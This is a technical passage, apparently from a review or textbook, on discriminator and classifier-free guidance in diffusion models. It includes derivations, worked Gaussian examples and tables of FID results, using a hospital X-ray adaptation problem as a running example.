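No existing label names the hospital's own machine, and guiding toward the nearest available one, however exactly, samples the wrong distribution. But the hospital can train a different classifier, one that distinguishes its own X-rays from the base model's samples. Kim and colleagues call this discriminator guidance. One generates a set of base samples, adds noise to both sets at random levels, and trains a network D(x, t) to output the probability that a noisy image came from the target set. With equal numbers from each set, the best possible D is q_t/(q_t + p_t), so

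$$\frac{D(x,t)}{1-D(x,t)}=\frac{q_t(x)}{p_t(x)}=h_t(x).$$

For an ideal discriminator D, the gradient of the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), is the exact correction. Training the discriminator requires only samples from the two distributions, whereas Doob's matching requires a known density ratio. If the sample sets differ in size, the estimated ratio is off by a constant factor, which does not affect the gradient. In the earlier two-mode example, h is 0.41 at x = 2 and σ = 2, so the ideal discriminator outputs 0.29 there, and the gradient of its log-odds is the required −0.42. The discriminator has learned the 90-to-10 split, which a classifier for "left" or "right" does not learn.

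Kim and colleagues used the method mainly to correct a model's errors on its own training distribution. They also tested it on a harder two-dimensional problem, in which the base distribution had modes in two opposite corners of a square and the target had modes in the other two. The guided samples moved to the correct corners.

Adding a discriminator to a strong ImageNet model that already used guidance lowered FID from 2.27 to 1.83, raised recall from 0.57 to 0.64 and lowered precision from 0.83 to 0.78. Real validation images scored 1.68, 0.66 and 0.75 on the same measures, so all three moved toward the real data. The drop in precision is a good sign here, because ordinary classifier guidance pushes precision above that of real images. The method also takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, generating the base samples took an hour and training the discriminator took ten minutes, compared with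 480 hours to train the diffusion model.

Kim and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the target to the guided distribution by the error in the starting noise plus

$$\frac12\int_0^T g(t)^2\;\mathbb E_{x\sim q_t}\big\|\nabla\log h_t(x)-\hat c_t(x)\big\|^2\,dt,$$

where ĉ_t is the discriminator's estimate of the correction and g(t)² is the rate at which the process adds noise. Setting ĉ_t to zero gives the unguided model. The bound therefore promises an improvement only if the error in the estimated correction is smaller, on average, than the correction itself. When the base is already close to the target, the true correction is small and a mediocre discriminator can easily do harm.

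Two newer methods change what the classifier compares. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) run a frozen flow-matching model backward from real images to find the intermediate states that lead to them. Their classifier learns to distinguish these states from the ones the sampler visits, and its gradient moves samples toward the states found from real images. They report better FID on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images, but have no guarantee for the classifier version.

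*Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues, 2026) estimates the density ratio from Inception features of the predicted clean image. On CIFAR-10, this cut FID against unseen test images from 9.76 to 6.71, with little visible change in the images. The guidance worked best when applied only at the very end of sampling. Guidance that late cannot move samples between well-separated groups, whose proportions are settled much earlier, so the result is better evidence of how FID behaves than of a closer match to the target distribution.

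### Why a small reference set is not enough

Suppose the hospital trains a discriminator on its 100 X-rays and 1,900 base samples, using Inception's 2,048 features. With more features than points, a flat boundary can separate the 2,000 points under any labeling, barring exact coincidences. A linear classifier will therefore separate the two sets perfectly even if the hospital's X-rays come from the base distribution, in which case the true correction is zero. Training can then reduce the loss further just by scaling up the weights, which makes the gradient larger even though it reflects only which 100 patients happened to be in the set.

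Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse this failure in *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*. They show that a discriminator can have very low cross-entropy while its guidance moves samples arbitrarily far from the target in KL divergence. They also prove, in one dimension, that the gradient error grows without limit as a discriminator becomes more confident about every training example. The problem gets worse as the target and base distributions overlap more, because their examples lie close together and the discriminator's output has to change sharply between them. The distributions normally overlap when one refines a good base model.

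Adding fresh noise in every training pass limits memorisation mainly at high noise levels, where the noisy versions of different X-rays overlap and the discriminator has to learn what they share, such as contrast and framing. At low noise, the 100 images remain distinct enough for it to memorise. This is a reason to rely on such a discriminator mostly early in sampling, when noise is high, although the proportions it learns there are still those of 100 patients.

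Label smoothing, which replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme values, can also keep the classifier from becoming extremely confident. *Guided Transfer Learning for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained this way to separate a new domain from the original one. However, smoothing also caps the density ratios that the classifier can represent.

Verine and colleagues instead train the discriminator's gradient directly, so that the base score plus this gradient predicts the noise added to target images. On CIFAR-10, their method reached an FID of 1.91, against 1.94 with the standard discriminator and 1.96 with no discriminator, but training took more than three times as long per image. The standard discriminator's gain is much smaller here than in Kim and colleagues' own experiments, where it lowered FID from 2.03 to 1.77.

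Training the gradient directly doesn't solve the hospital's problem either. With only 100 target images, the gradient that minimises this loss turns the base score into the score of those 100 images with noise added, and a sampler that exactly follows that score reproduces the hospital's own X-rays.

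## Classifier-free guidance: how it works and what it trades away

Classifier guidance needs a second network that works on noisy images, and that network's gradients may be poor even when its probabilities are good. Classifier-free guidance gets the correction for a label or prompt c from the diffusion model itself. Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c)-\nabla\log p_t(x_t),$$

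so a model that estimates the score both with and without the condition can do without a classifier. Practically every large image generator relies on this method.

### One network, two predictions

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) trains a single network to predict noise both with and without a label. Each training step takes an image and its label, sometimes replaces the label with a "no label" value ∅, adds noise to the image, and adjusts the network to predict that noise. Dropping the label 10 or 20 percent of the time worked about equally well, and dropping it 50 percent of the time worked worse. Text-to-image models use an empty prompt as ∅.

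At every sampling step the network runs twice on the same noisy image, and the sampler replaces the usual noise prediction with

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

At w = 1, the unconditional terms cancel, leaving the conditional prediction. When w is greater than 1, the sampler extrapolates past that prediction. Some users replace the empty prompt with a description of what they want to avoid, such as "blurry", and the same formula pushes samples away from that description.

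The second pass doubles the computation per step. On 128 × 128 ImageNet images, Ho and Salimans reached an FID of 2.43 with 256 steps, against 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance with about as many steps. When Ho and Salimans used 128 steps, which made the total computation comparable, their best FID was 3.02.

The difference between two network outputs is generally not the gradient of any function, so it can't be the gradient of a classifier. Ho and Salimans conclude that guidance can improve FID without an adversarial attack on an image classifier. One suspicion had been that classifier guidance improved FID through such an attack.

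Classifier-free guidance works without retraining only for conditions the model has already learned. If the hospital's base model has learned the prompt "chest X-ray, pneumonia", guidance can use it immediately. But the model cannot take the hospital's 100 example images as input, and the guidance formula does not produce a conditional score for them.

The unconditional prediction also depends on training and may not be what a user expects. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (Floros, Koritska et al., 2026) describes a case of this in current image-editing models, including Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.2. These models receive a source image and a written instruction, and guidance drops only the instruction. When training drops the instruction, the network still has to predict an edited image, so it learns something like the average of all plausible edits, although a user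 might expect an empty instruction to leave the source unchanged. Guided sampling brings that average into the result. Floros and colleagues replace the text-free prediction with one that points toward the source image, only during the earliest steps, and keep the difference between the two predictions unchanged. This generally preserved the source better while still following the instruction.

### FID against Inception Score

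Ho and Salimans measured the effect of w with FID and the Inception Score. The latter uses an image classifier and is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the predicted classes vary across the set. It involves no comparison with real images, so a sampler that produced one perfectly recognisable picture per class would get the maximum score. Their scale counts only the excess over plain conditioning, so the values of w here are theirs plus 1:

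| w | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

The FIDs are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern has held up. A little guidance brings the samples as a set closer to the real images. More guidance makes individual images even easier to recognise but moves the set as a whole further from the real images, and by w = 2 the FID at both resolutions is worse than with no extra guidance.

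### Lost variety and oversaturated colours

Users of text-to-image models often choose scales well above 2 because the images then follow the prompt better. Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, measured the trade-off on a model with about a billion parameters, using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Raising w from 1 to 8.5 increased the CLIP score, a network's rating of how well an image matches its caption, from 0.278 to 0.306, but worsened FID from 24.7 to 31.2.

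Even mild guidance reduces variety somewhat. In *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025) compared constant guidance with guidance applied only at middle noise levels. They tested two sizes of EDM2, a strong family of ImageNet models, at guidance scales tuned for the best FID. Constant guidance had lower recall, at 0.57 against 0.61 for the small model and 0.65 against 0.68 for the large one. Its precision was equal for the small model and slightly lower for the large one.

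Strong guidance also oversaturates colours, as Ho and Salimans already noticed in their own samples. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, studied this in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates compressed codes. As w rose, the codes grew larger in norm, and the decoded images became more saturated. The formula suggests why. Applied to predicted clean images, it reads

$$\hat x_0(\varnothing)+w\,\big[\hat x_0(c)-\hat x_0(\varnothing)\big],$$

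and nothing keeps this sum within the range of real data. In the two-mode example, take the right mode as the condition. At x = 2 and σ = 2, the unconditional prediction is 1.50 and the conditional one is 2.00. With w = 7 the guided prediction is about 5, six standard deviations beyond the centre of the right mode. Later steps pull the sample back only partly. Jin and colleagues' remedy is to rotate the prediction toward the condition instead of extrapolating, which limits its norm to at most 1.41 times that of the conditional prediction.

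### Why mild guidance can improve FID

Like classifier guidance, classifier-free guidance probably improves FID because it compensates for some of the errors in samples at w = 1.

The best scales fit this explanation. The small EDM2 model has an FID of 2.56 without guidance and does best at w = 1.4, while the large one starts at 1.91 and does best at w = 1.2. For a model of celebrity faces, Galashov and colleagues found no constant scale that improved on plain conditional sampling. But the best scale also depends on the measure. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) reports a best constant scale of 1.7 for the large EDM2 model when tuned for Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features instead of FID. So one can't determine the right amount of compensation from either score.

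Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, explain this more specifically. Training heavily penalizes a network for assigning too little probability to any training image, so a network of limited capacity spreads its density too widely. Some samples then land in regions it has learned badly and come out as the broken images. The unconditional prediction has the same fault, but worse, because it must cover all classes with a small share of the training. The small EDM2 model has an FID of 11.67 when it generates without labels. Because the unconditional density is more spread out, the ratio of the conditional density to it falls with distance from the real data. The gradient of this ratio therefore points toward the data as well as toward the class.

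If this is right, guidance should still work when the second prediction has the same condition and is merely worse. Karras and colleagues call this autoguidance. They replaced the unconditional prediction with that of a smaller copy of the model that had received a fraction of the training, kept the label in both, and used the same formula. These are their FIDs for 512 × 512 ImageNet images, with the best w in brackets:

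| Guidance | Small EDM2 | Large EDM2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Classifier-free, constant | 2.23 (1.4) | 1.81 (1.2) |
| Classifier-free, middle noise levels only | 1.68 (2.1) | 1.40 (2.0) |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 (2.1) | 1.25 (2.05) |

Autoguidance improves FID far more than ordinary classifier-free guidance does, without exaggerating the class. It also works for unconditional generation, where it lowers FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

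In a second experiment, Karras and colleagues tested the mechanism by damaging the small model. Randomly switching off 5 percent of its internal signals (dropout) raised FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and a copy with 10 percent dropout scored 15.00. Guiding the 5 percent model with the 10 percent model brought FID back to 2.55 at w = 2.25. This is close to the expected scale if errors grow in proportion to dropout, since extrapolating from 10 percent through 5 percent reaches zero at w = 2. Adding input noise instead of dropout gave the same result, with full recovery at w = 2.00. But when one copy had dropout and the other had input noise, guidance didn't help at any scale. For guidance to work, the two models have to make similar errors, with the guiding model making larger ones.

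I find it hard to explain these results without error compensation, though they don't prove that the guided samples follow the conditional distribution.

 In Karras and colleagues' two-dimensional toy problem, guidance overshoots and leaves a narrower distribution than the true one.

Training the weak copy added 3.6 percent to the compute needed to train the small model and about 11 percent for the large one, but developers of large image generators rarely release suitable early or smaller versions. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) avoids the extra model by running the same network twice, with dropout switched on in the second pass. This approach warrants caution because Karras and colleagues found that a weak copy made by artificially degrading an otherwise intact main model did not work at all.

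Autoguidance moves samples toward the distribution the model should have learned from its training data. This helps correct a base model's errors, but autoguidance uses no information about the hospital's target.

### Guidance at some noise levels only

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues isolated the harm guidance does by studying a one-dimensional problem with exact scores, where guidance has no errors to correct. The conditional distribution had two modes, and with w = 6 at every noise level, the samples almost entirely missed one of them. Switching guidance off at high noise restored the missing mode, while switching it off at low noise changed little.

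At high noise, the conditional and unconditional predictions are each close to an average over many images, so the difference between them is nearly the same for every sample. Guidance therefore pushes all the samples in much the same direction before they have separated into groups. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw images from real models converge on a few "template" compositions per prompt.

Their remedy is to use w above 1 only between two noise levels and w = 1 elsewhere. For the large EDM2 model, the best FID came from guiding 6 of the 32 steps, at σ between 0.19 and 1.61. With Stable Diffusion XL, guiding half the steps at w = 16, in a range chosen by eye, gave crisp images with more variety and less oversaturation than constant guidance. Skipping the unconditional pass outside that range also made sampling over 20 percent faster.

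Limiting the range of guidance is consistent with the earlier finding that a sampler must correct proportions while the noise is still high. The conditional network already supplies the whole correction for the label at w = 1, so limiting the range removes only the amplification beyond that.

### Learning the scale

A single scale for all classes and noise levels is a crude choice, and Galashov and colleagues learn a more flexible one. They freeze the diffusion model and train a small network that outputs w from the condition c, the current noise level t and the next level s. For each training image, they

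1. add noise up to level t and take one guided step down to s, giving x̃_s;
2. add noise to the same clean image directly up to level s, giving x_s;
3. adjust the small network so that the two kinds of noisy image have the same distribution.

The loss is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde x_s-x_s\|^{\beta}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb E\,\|\tilde x_s-\tilde x_s'\|^{\beta},$$

where x̃_s and x̃′_s are two independent guided results and β lies between 0 and 2. The first term draws guided samples toward the correct ones, and the second rewards them for spreading out. At λ = 1 this is MMD with a distance-based kernel, apart from a term that doesn't depend on w.

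Matching the distributions image by image is stricter than necessary, and a scale that depends only on c, s and t can rarely do it exactly. The actual goal is to match the distribution over all images. Galashov and colleagues tried this first, but the gradients were too noisy for training to work.

On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, FID was 4.46 at w = 1, 2.40 with the best constant scale, 2.11 with the best limited range and 1.99 with learned scales. The learned scales exceeded 1 over roughly the same noise levels as the best limited range. They also varied by class, with no extra guidance for prairie chickens and the most for paintbrushes. On COCO, the learned scales gave an FID of 18.0 and a CLIP score of 0.295, while a constant scale of 8.5 gave an FID of 31.2. That gap probably overstates the benefit of learning, because 8.5 is far above the mild scales that usually minimise FID.

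Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, instead learn a schedule that reduces the KL divergence between the sampler's output distribution and one proportional to p(x) p(c | x)^λ, where the user chooses λ. They estimate the divergence from the frozen model's samples and scores. On four models, the schedules made images match their conditions better at a comparable FID. Because the method relies on the model's scores, it cannot independently detect errors in them, whereas Galashov and colleagues compare guided samples with real images. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) learns the schedule with an adversarial objective.

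All of these methods set how far to move along the difference between two existing predictions. The hospital could tune w on its 100 X-rays, but if neither prediction reflects its machine's contrast, no value of w will reliably reproduce that contrast.

### The same formula between two models

The missing direction can come from a second model that has learned the target. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Guidance*, fine-tune a copy of the base model on target images and combine its prediction with that of the original:

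$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t)+w\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t)\big].$$

If we omit the label c and assume both networks are exact, the bracket is proportional to ∇ log q_t − ∇ log p_t, which is the exact correction ∇ log h_t. At w = 1, the base terms cancel and the sampler uses only the fine-tuned copy. Zhong and colleagues set w to 1.5, which exaggerates the differences between the target and the base.

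The method keeps the original weights frozen but requires additional training. Each fine-tuned copy took 24,000 training steps, or about six hours on one A100 graphics card. Sampling takes the same amount of compute as classifier-free guidance, with one pass through each model. If the fine-tuning uses a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, switching the adapter off gives the base prediction without storing a second full model.

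Ordinary classifier-free guidance can also use the fine-tuned copy's own unconditional prediction, but Zhong and colleagues got better results on all seven of their datasets using the original base model's prediction instead. They attribute this to the copy's poor unconditional predictions. On photographs of cars, its FID was 6.57 with labels and 22.8 without. Training a separate unconditional copy for longer made the guided images worse.

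This seems to conflict with autoguidance, which deliberately uses a poor guiding model, but the two kinds of guiding model probably make different errors. An undertrained model spreads its density too widely, so moving away from its prediction pulls samples inward. A model that has overfitted a small dataset concentrates too tightly on the training images, and moving away from its prediction can push samples out of the target distribution. The original base model is a safer guide because its distribution is broad, but the fine-tuned copy can still overfit. Two of the datasets that Zhong and colleagues used contain more than 75,000 training images each, so their success there is little evidence of how the method would perform after fine-tuning on 100 X-rays.

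## Which distribution classifier-free guidance samples from

Many people who use classifier-free guidance believe that its samples follow

$$q_w(x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)^w\,p(x)^{1-w},$$

which is the power target p(x) p(c | x)^w of classifier guidance, written without the classifier. It is easy to see why. At any single noise level, the guided score w∇ log p_t(x | c) + (1 − w)∇ log p_t(x) is exactly the score of p_t(x | c)^w p_t(x)^(1−w), and at zero noise this density is q_w.

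But, as with classifier guidance, the densities at higher noise levels are not noised versions of q_w. Write N_t for the operation of adding noise up to level t. Bradley and Nakkiran stress that, in general,

$$N_t\big[p(\cdot\mid c)^w\,p^{\,1-w}\big]\;\neq\;N_t\big[p(\cdot\mid c)\big]^w\;N_t\big[p\big]^{1-w}.$$

A correct sampler would take powers before adding noise, as on the left, but guidance takes them afterward. The two sides agree at w = 0 and w = 1. At other scales, guided samples generally do not follow q_w, even with exact scores and infinitely fine steps.

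### A Gaussian case

Bradley and Nakkiran work out an example in which every distribution has a closed form. The conditional distribution is N(0, 1) and the unconditional one is N(0, 2), so q_w is a Gaussian with variance 2/(w + 1), which is 0.5 at w = 3.

After noise of variance s is added, q_3 has variance 0.5 + s, but the guided score is that of a Gaussian with variance (1 + s)(2 + s)/(4 + s). At s = 1, the two variances are 1.5 and 1.2. The score of a centred Gaussian is −x divided by its variance, so guidance at this noise level pulls samples toward zero 25 percent too strongly. The pull is too strong at every positive noise level, and the final samples have too little variance.

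How narrow depends on the sampler. The random one (DDPM) ends with variance (2 − 2^(2−2w))/(2w − 1) and the deterministic one (DDIM) with 2^(1−w):

| w | Variance of q_w | Random sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3875 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.002 |

For large w, the random sampler's variance is about half that of q_w. (Bradley and Nakkiran write "about twice", which is a slip, since their own formulas give half.)

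In this example, the deterministic sampler produces a distribution of the intended form but with the wrong exponent. Setting w = 3 produces exactly q_7, and a user who wants q_3 can get it by setting w = 2. Adjusting w doesn't fix the error in general. Bradley and Nakkiran's second example has two well-separated clusters, with one cluster as the condition. The label is almost certain at every clean point, so q_w is practically the conditional distribution for any w of 1 or more. Yet both samplers shift the cluster's mean, and the deterministic one also makes its shape lopsided, so no exponent describes their output.

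The distribution q_w achieves the best possible tradeoff between matching the condition and staying close to the base distribution, so guidance that doesn't sample from q_w does worse on that tradeoff. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping Gaussian classes in the plane. For the same average match to the condition, the guided samples are further from the base in KL divergence than the corresponding power distribution is. At w = 5, the clouds of guided samples are too narrow, and some samples land where the original data have little probability.

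### Denoising and sharpening

For the random sampler, Bradley and Nakkiran found an exact description of what each step does. It involves Langevin dynamics, a method that repeatedly moves a sample a little way along a distribution's score and adds fresh noise. Run for long enough, it produces samples from that distribution. Write s_c and s_u for the conditional and unconditional scores. The score term in a guided step then splits into two parts:

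$$\beta_t\big[w\,s_c+(1-w)\,s_u\big]=\tfrac12\beta_t\,s_c+\tfrac12\beta_t\big[(2w-1)\,s_c+(2-2w)\,s_u\big].$$

The first part belongs to an ordinary deterministic denoising step for p(x | c). The second part, together with the fresh noise, is a Langevin step toward the noisy power density with exponent 2w − 1, which is 5 at w = 3. So the sampler alternates between denoising and sharpening, a scheme known as predictor-corrector sampling.

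This explains the factor of two in the Gaussian case. With exponent 2w − 1, the power distribution has variance 1/w, and the random sampler's variance approaches this value as w grows. At w = 3, the sampler's final variance is 0.3875 instead of 0.333 because one Langevin step per noise level is too few to reach the sharper distribution.

The equivalence holds only for infinitely fine steps, and Bradley and Nakkiran give no equivalent result for the deterministic sampler. On Stable Diffusion XL, they compared 200 guided random steps with 100 pairs of denoising and Langevin steps at exponent 2w − 1, and the guidance looked about equally strong. Adding more Langevin steps at each level tended to improve the images. With enough of them, some conditional samples looked good even at w = 1, where there is no sharpening. Better sampling can therefore achieve part of what users want from guidance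 without changing the target distribution.

In principle, the same scheme can sample from q_w if it uses exponent w in the Langevin steps and takes many of them at every noise level, which requires correspondingly more compute.

### An exact formula for the deterministic sampler

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the distribution that the deterministic sampler produces with exact scores:

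$$\hat q_w(x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)^w\,p(x)^{1-w}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{w(w-1)}{2}\int_0^T g(s)^2\,\big\|\nabla\log p_s(X_s\mid c)-\nabla\log p_s(X_s)\big\|^2\,ds\Big).$$

Here g(s)² is again the noising rate, and X_s is the path that the guided equation traces between the final sample x and its starting noise. Strictly, the integral starts at a tiny positive noise level, because the scores can diverge at zero. The exponential penalizes disagreement between the two scores, summed along the whole path. Samples whose paths cross regions of strong disagreement are therefore rarer than under q_w. If the disagreement is the same everywhere, the penalty is constant and normalization removes it.

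The Gaussian case confirms the formula. Let s be the variance of the added noise, so that g² = 1, and take w = 3. The two scores at X_s differ by X_s/((1 + s)(2 + s)) in size, and the path ending at x satisfies X_s² = 4x²(1 + s)³/(2 + s)². The integral is then

$$4x^2\int_0^\infty\frac{1+s}{(2+s)^4}\,ds=\frac{x^2}{3}.$$

Multiplying by w(w − 1)/2 = 3 gives a penalty of exp(−x²). The density of q_3 is also proportional to exp(−x²), so the product is proportional to exp(−2x²). The penalty therefore raises the precision (one over the variance) from 2 to 4, which gives the variance of 0.25 in the table.

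Jiang and Ma also tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The base distribution gives all ten equal weight, and the conditional distribution gives four neighbouring points twice the weight of the others. The distribution of their 200,000 guided samples was within about 2 percent of the prediction in total variation, meaning that at most about 2 percent of the samples would have to move to another point to match it.

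In the same test, the four favoured points have equal shares under q_w at every w, but guided sampling did not preserve them. At w = 3, the rarest of the four appeared 0.67 times as often as the most common. At w = 9, it appeared only 0.10 times as often, and the two favoured points next to the unfavoured ones almost vanished.

The formula is exact but hard to use directly on an image model, since the penalty depends on the whole path and on exact scores. Jiang and Ma use it to design a schedule. When w varies with the noise level, an equivalent form of the formula multiplies p(x | c) by a path integral in which each level has weight β(s)(w(s) − 1). Because β rises about 200-fold from clean data to noise, a constant w puts far more weight on the noisiest levels. Their schedule compensates:

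$$w(t)=1+C\,(\bar w-1)\,\frac{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\beta(t)}.$$

Dividing by β evens out the weights. The factor √ᾱ_t gives more weight to levels at which the image is visible through the noise. The factor 1 − ᾱ_t reduces guidance near clean data, where score errors are large, and C keeps the average of w(t) − 1 equal to w̄ − 1. Only the division by β follows from the formula, while √ᾱ_t and 1 − ᾱ_t are plausible heuristics. The schedule also does not account for how the score disagreement changes along the path.

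On the circle, a version without the 1 − ᾱ_t factor raised the rarest-to-commonest ratio at w̄ = 9 from 0.10 to 0.81. Jiang and Ma then tried the full schedule on three versions of Stable Diffusion, with 8 sampling steps and 1,000 captions, and obtained these FIDs:

| Model | Constant, w = 7 | Schedule, w̄ = 7 | Constant, w = 23 | Schedule, w̄ = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 82.3 | 74.5 |
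| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 79.9 | 76.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 72.9 | 76.8 | 105.4 | 75.0 |

The schedule makes very strong guidance much less harmful, but its best FID does not beat that of the best constant scale on any of the three models. Small FID differences also mean little with only a thousand images. Part of the gain at w̄ = 23 seems to come from handling coarse steps better. With 32 steps, the FIDs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 72.8 for constant guidance and 70.0 for the schedule, and on version 2.1 they were almost equal. The effect on colour was more robust. On version 1.5 with 32 steps, a measure of saturation was 0.45 with constant guidance and 0.36 with the schedule, compared with 0.33 for real photographs.

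### Samples at the edge of the class

On the circle, guidance undersampled the points nearest the competing ones. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove a more extreme version of this for a case where the power w should have no effect. Two classes occupy separate intervals, for example [1, 2] and [−2, −1]. Each point's label is certain, so p(c | x) is either 0 or 1, and q_w equals p(x | c) for every positive w. Yet as w grows, the deterministic sampler's output for the right-hand class concentrates at 2, the end farthest from the other class.

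The reason is in how guidance pushes a noisy sample. The extra push is proportional to

$$(w-1)\;P(\text{other class}\mid x_t)\;\big(\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t,\text{this class}]-\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t,\text{other class}]\big).$$

When w is large, this push remains strong until the probability of the other class has fallen to about 1/w. By then the sample has overshot the interval. As the noise falls, the ordinary conditional score pulls the sample back, but it reaches the far edge too late to move much further in.

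The theorem is of little use at practical scales because its explicit conditions hold only when w exceeds roughly e^9000. Chidambaram and colleagues write that they did not try to lower this threshold, but their simulations cover ordinary scales. With two separate squares in the plane, samples gathered visibly on the far side of the chosen square at w = 4, and at larger scales some fell outside it. When the classes are overlapping Gaussians, N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), the chosen class has no boundary, and for large w most samples land beyond roughly √w.

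Score errors can make this worse. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any positive average score error, however small, there are a data distribution and a pair of slightly wrong scores for which a sufficiently large w sends almost all samples outside the data's support. In their construction, the scores are wrong only in a region far from the data. Noisy data almost never visit this region, so the error barely affects the training loss. Guided samples do enter it as they move past the interval, and the wrong scores keep them there. This is an existence proof, and a particular network's errors may be less harmful.

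Strong guidance ruins images in practice. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 samples generated from the same starting noise at several guidance scales. In its examples, colours saturate and detail disappears at w = 10, and blocks of colour hide much of the object at w = 20. Two deterministic solvers gave similar results. On ImageNet, Chidambaram and colleagues got the best-looking classifier-guided images at a scale of 5, the largest they tried that kept pixel values within the valid range. They did not see the overshoot and return on ImageNet, even at a scale of 25, perhaps because its classes are not cleanly separated.

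Moving away from other classes can also be useful. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) argues that samples near the boundary between classes are ambiguous, and that large guidance scales improve images by keeping samples away from that boundary. But the hospital's target distribution includes borderline cases of pneumonia.

With more than two classes, the effect depends on a class's position relative to the others. Bradley and Nakkiran tested three clusters arranged in a line. The deterministic sampler's output was symmetric around the middle cluster but lopsided around the outer two. Jin and colleagues similarly find that, with many classes in high dimensions, samples concentrate at the edge only for what they call "surface classes".

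### When guidance recovers the conditional distribution

Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, reach a much more favourable conclusion, proving that in sufficiently high dimension guided samples follow p(x | c) for any w. They assume exact scores, the random sampler, and data from two Gaussian classes of equal width in d dimensions, centred at m and −m, where the length of m grows like √d.

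The analysis splits sampling into two stages, before and after speciation, the point when the sample commits to a class. Before speciation, guidance pushes the sample toward the chosen class and makes it overshoot. Afterward, the other class has almost no probability, so the conditional and unconditional scores coincide and guidance has no effect. The sample's details form in this later stage, under the correct score. In finite dimension d, the early stage leaves a relative overshoot of order 1/√d and somewhat reduces the variance. In simulations with w = 16, the overshoot was obvious for d = 2 and almost absent for d = 200.

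This doesn't contradict the edge result, because the two proofs take different limits. Chidambaram and colleagues fix the classes and let w grow, while Pavasovic and colleagues fix w and let the classes move apart. Dimension matters only indirectly, because the extra push acts only along the line through the two centres. Raising d to 200 is therefore equivalent to placing two classes of width 1 at −14 and 14 on a line.

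High dimension without separation doesn't help. If the Gaussian example is repeated independently in a thousand coordinates, each coordinate still ends with variance 0.25 at w = 3. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a closed-form result for high-dimensional Gaussians that also differs from the power distribution. Guidance needs the conditional and unconditional scores to agree once the sample's class is settled. This is plausible for a few distinct labels but much less so for overlapping prompts such as "a dog" and "a brown dog". *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026) finds that distortion sets in through a phase transition that depends on the number of classes.

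The choice of sampler is just as important. The random sampler's fresh noise gradually erases the early overshoot. The deterministic sampler adds none, so once guidance has faded, each sample stays the same number of standard deviations from the class centre until the end. Let z be that number, and let a be the length of m divided by the noise level σ, so that a rises from 0 as sampling proceeds. For two distant Gaussian classes of equal width, the guided equation reduces to

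$$\frac{dz}{da}=(w-1)\,\big[1-\tanh(a^2+az)\big].$$

In a numerical solution of the equation starting from z = 0, the median sample lies about 0.6 standard deviations beyond the class centre at w = 2 and 1.3 at w = 4. The distance between the classes doesn't appear in the equation, so moving them further apart doesn't remove the shift. The shift affects only one of the d directions, but that direction distinguishes the classes.

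Real image models match the theory in part. Pavasovic and colleagues found that the difference between the two scores rises and then falls during sampling in several of them, as in their Gaussian mixtures. But the form of the guidance still affects the output, which it would hardly do if these models had reached the limit. When Pavasovic and colleagues made the push proportional to the score difference raised to a power below 1, FID on the small EDM2 model fell from 2.23 to 1.86 and recall rose from 0.58 to 0.60.

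*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reports experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B in which some variety remains even at high guidance scales. As w rises, a growing share of the samples resemble one typical output, which is the output the sampler reaches when its starting point has no coarse structure.

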